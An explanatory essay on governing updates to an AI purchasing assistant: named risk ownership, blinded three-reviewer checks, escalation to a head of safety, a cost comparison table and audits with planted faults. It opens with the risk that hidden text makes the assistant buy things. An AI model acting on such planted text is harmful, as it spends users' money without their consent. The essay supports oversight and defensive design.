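The head of the purchasing product owns the risk that hidden text makes the assistant buy something. She remains responsible for it after the release and pays for repairs out of her own budget. Writing down her name is easy, but it is harder to give her the time and money to manage the risk, and she may have to drop a feature that customers want.

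Three reviewers each spend two days on every update. They get the software and a description of what it should do, but don't see the engineer's test report or each other's results until each has recorded a verdict. This takes 240 working days a year, more than one full-time job. Much of that time goes to repeating work that the engineer or another reviewer has already done, which independent review requires. Experiments on blinded checks suggest that people don't slack off much under these conditions. The reviewers should also differ in training if possible, though this makes them harder to hire.

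Any objection pauses the update and sends it to the head of safety, who alone can stop it. She doesn't report to the head of the purchasing product. If she overrules an objection, she writes down why. At the catch and false-alarm rates used above, she would deal with 13 or 14 paused updates a year, nearly 10 of them safe. The company has to pay for somebody senior enough to refuse a popular product and expert enough to recognise a weak objection, and for a deputy to cover when she is away.

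She has two working days to decide. After that the case goes to the chief executive, and the update stays paused until one of them acts, so nobody can approve it by keeping quiet. If every case took the full two days, delays would total about 27 days a year, spread over several updates. The deadline might also push her into a hasty decision when the evidence is unclear. Two days is far too long for a test that is already running and might be doing harm, so staff should pause it before debating what to do.

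Whether all this is worthwhile depends on how good her judgement is. Suppose she upholds nine in ten correct objections and dismisses four in five wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Unsafe updates released per year | Safe updates blocked per year | Reviewer-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 1.6 | 3.6 | 80 |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 1.4 | 1.0 | 240 |
| Three reviewers, any objection goes to the head of safety | 0.6 | 2.0 | 240 |

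The full arrangement uses 160 more reviewer-days than a single reviewer to prevent about one more unsafe update a year, and it blocks fewer safe ones. That would be worth the extra time if an unsafe update could empty thousands of bank accounts, but not if it only led to a few refunds. The benefit would be smaller if the reviewers tended to miss the same problems, or if the head of safety dismissed good objections because she was tired of bad ones.

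An auditor who reports to the board therefore tests both the reviewers and the head of safety. She plants faults in copies of the software that will never reach customers, keeps a secret list of them, and records which reviewers object and what the head of safety does next. She needs enough technical skill to invent convincing faults, and every test takes reviewers' time. If each reviewer saw 20 planted faults a year, reaching 100 per reviewer would take five years, and by then the software and staff would have changed. The company would therefore have to pay for more tests or accept a rough estimate.

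She could also settle a question that the mammogram experiments left open by giving the same faulty software to three reviewers for two days each and to a single reviewer for six. If the single reviewer caught as many faults, the company could do without the other two reviewers and keep its risk owner, deadline and head of safety.
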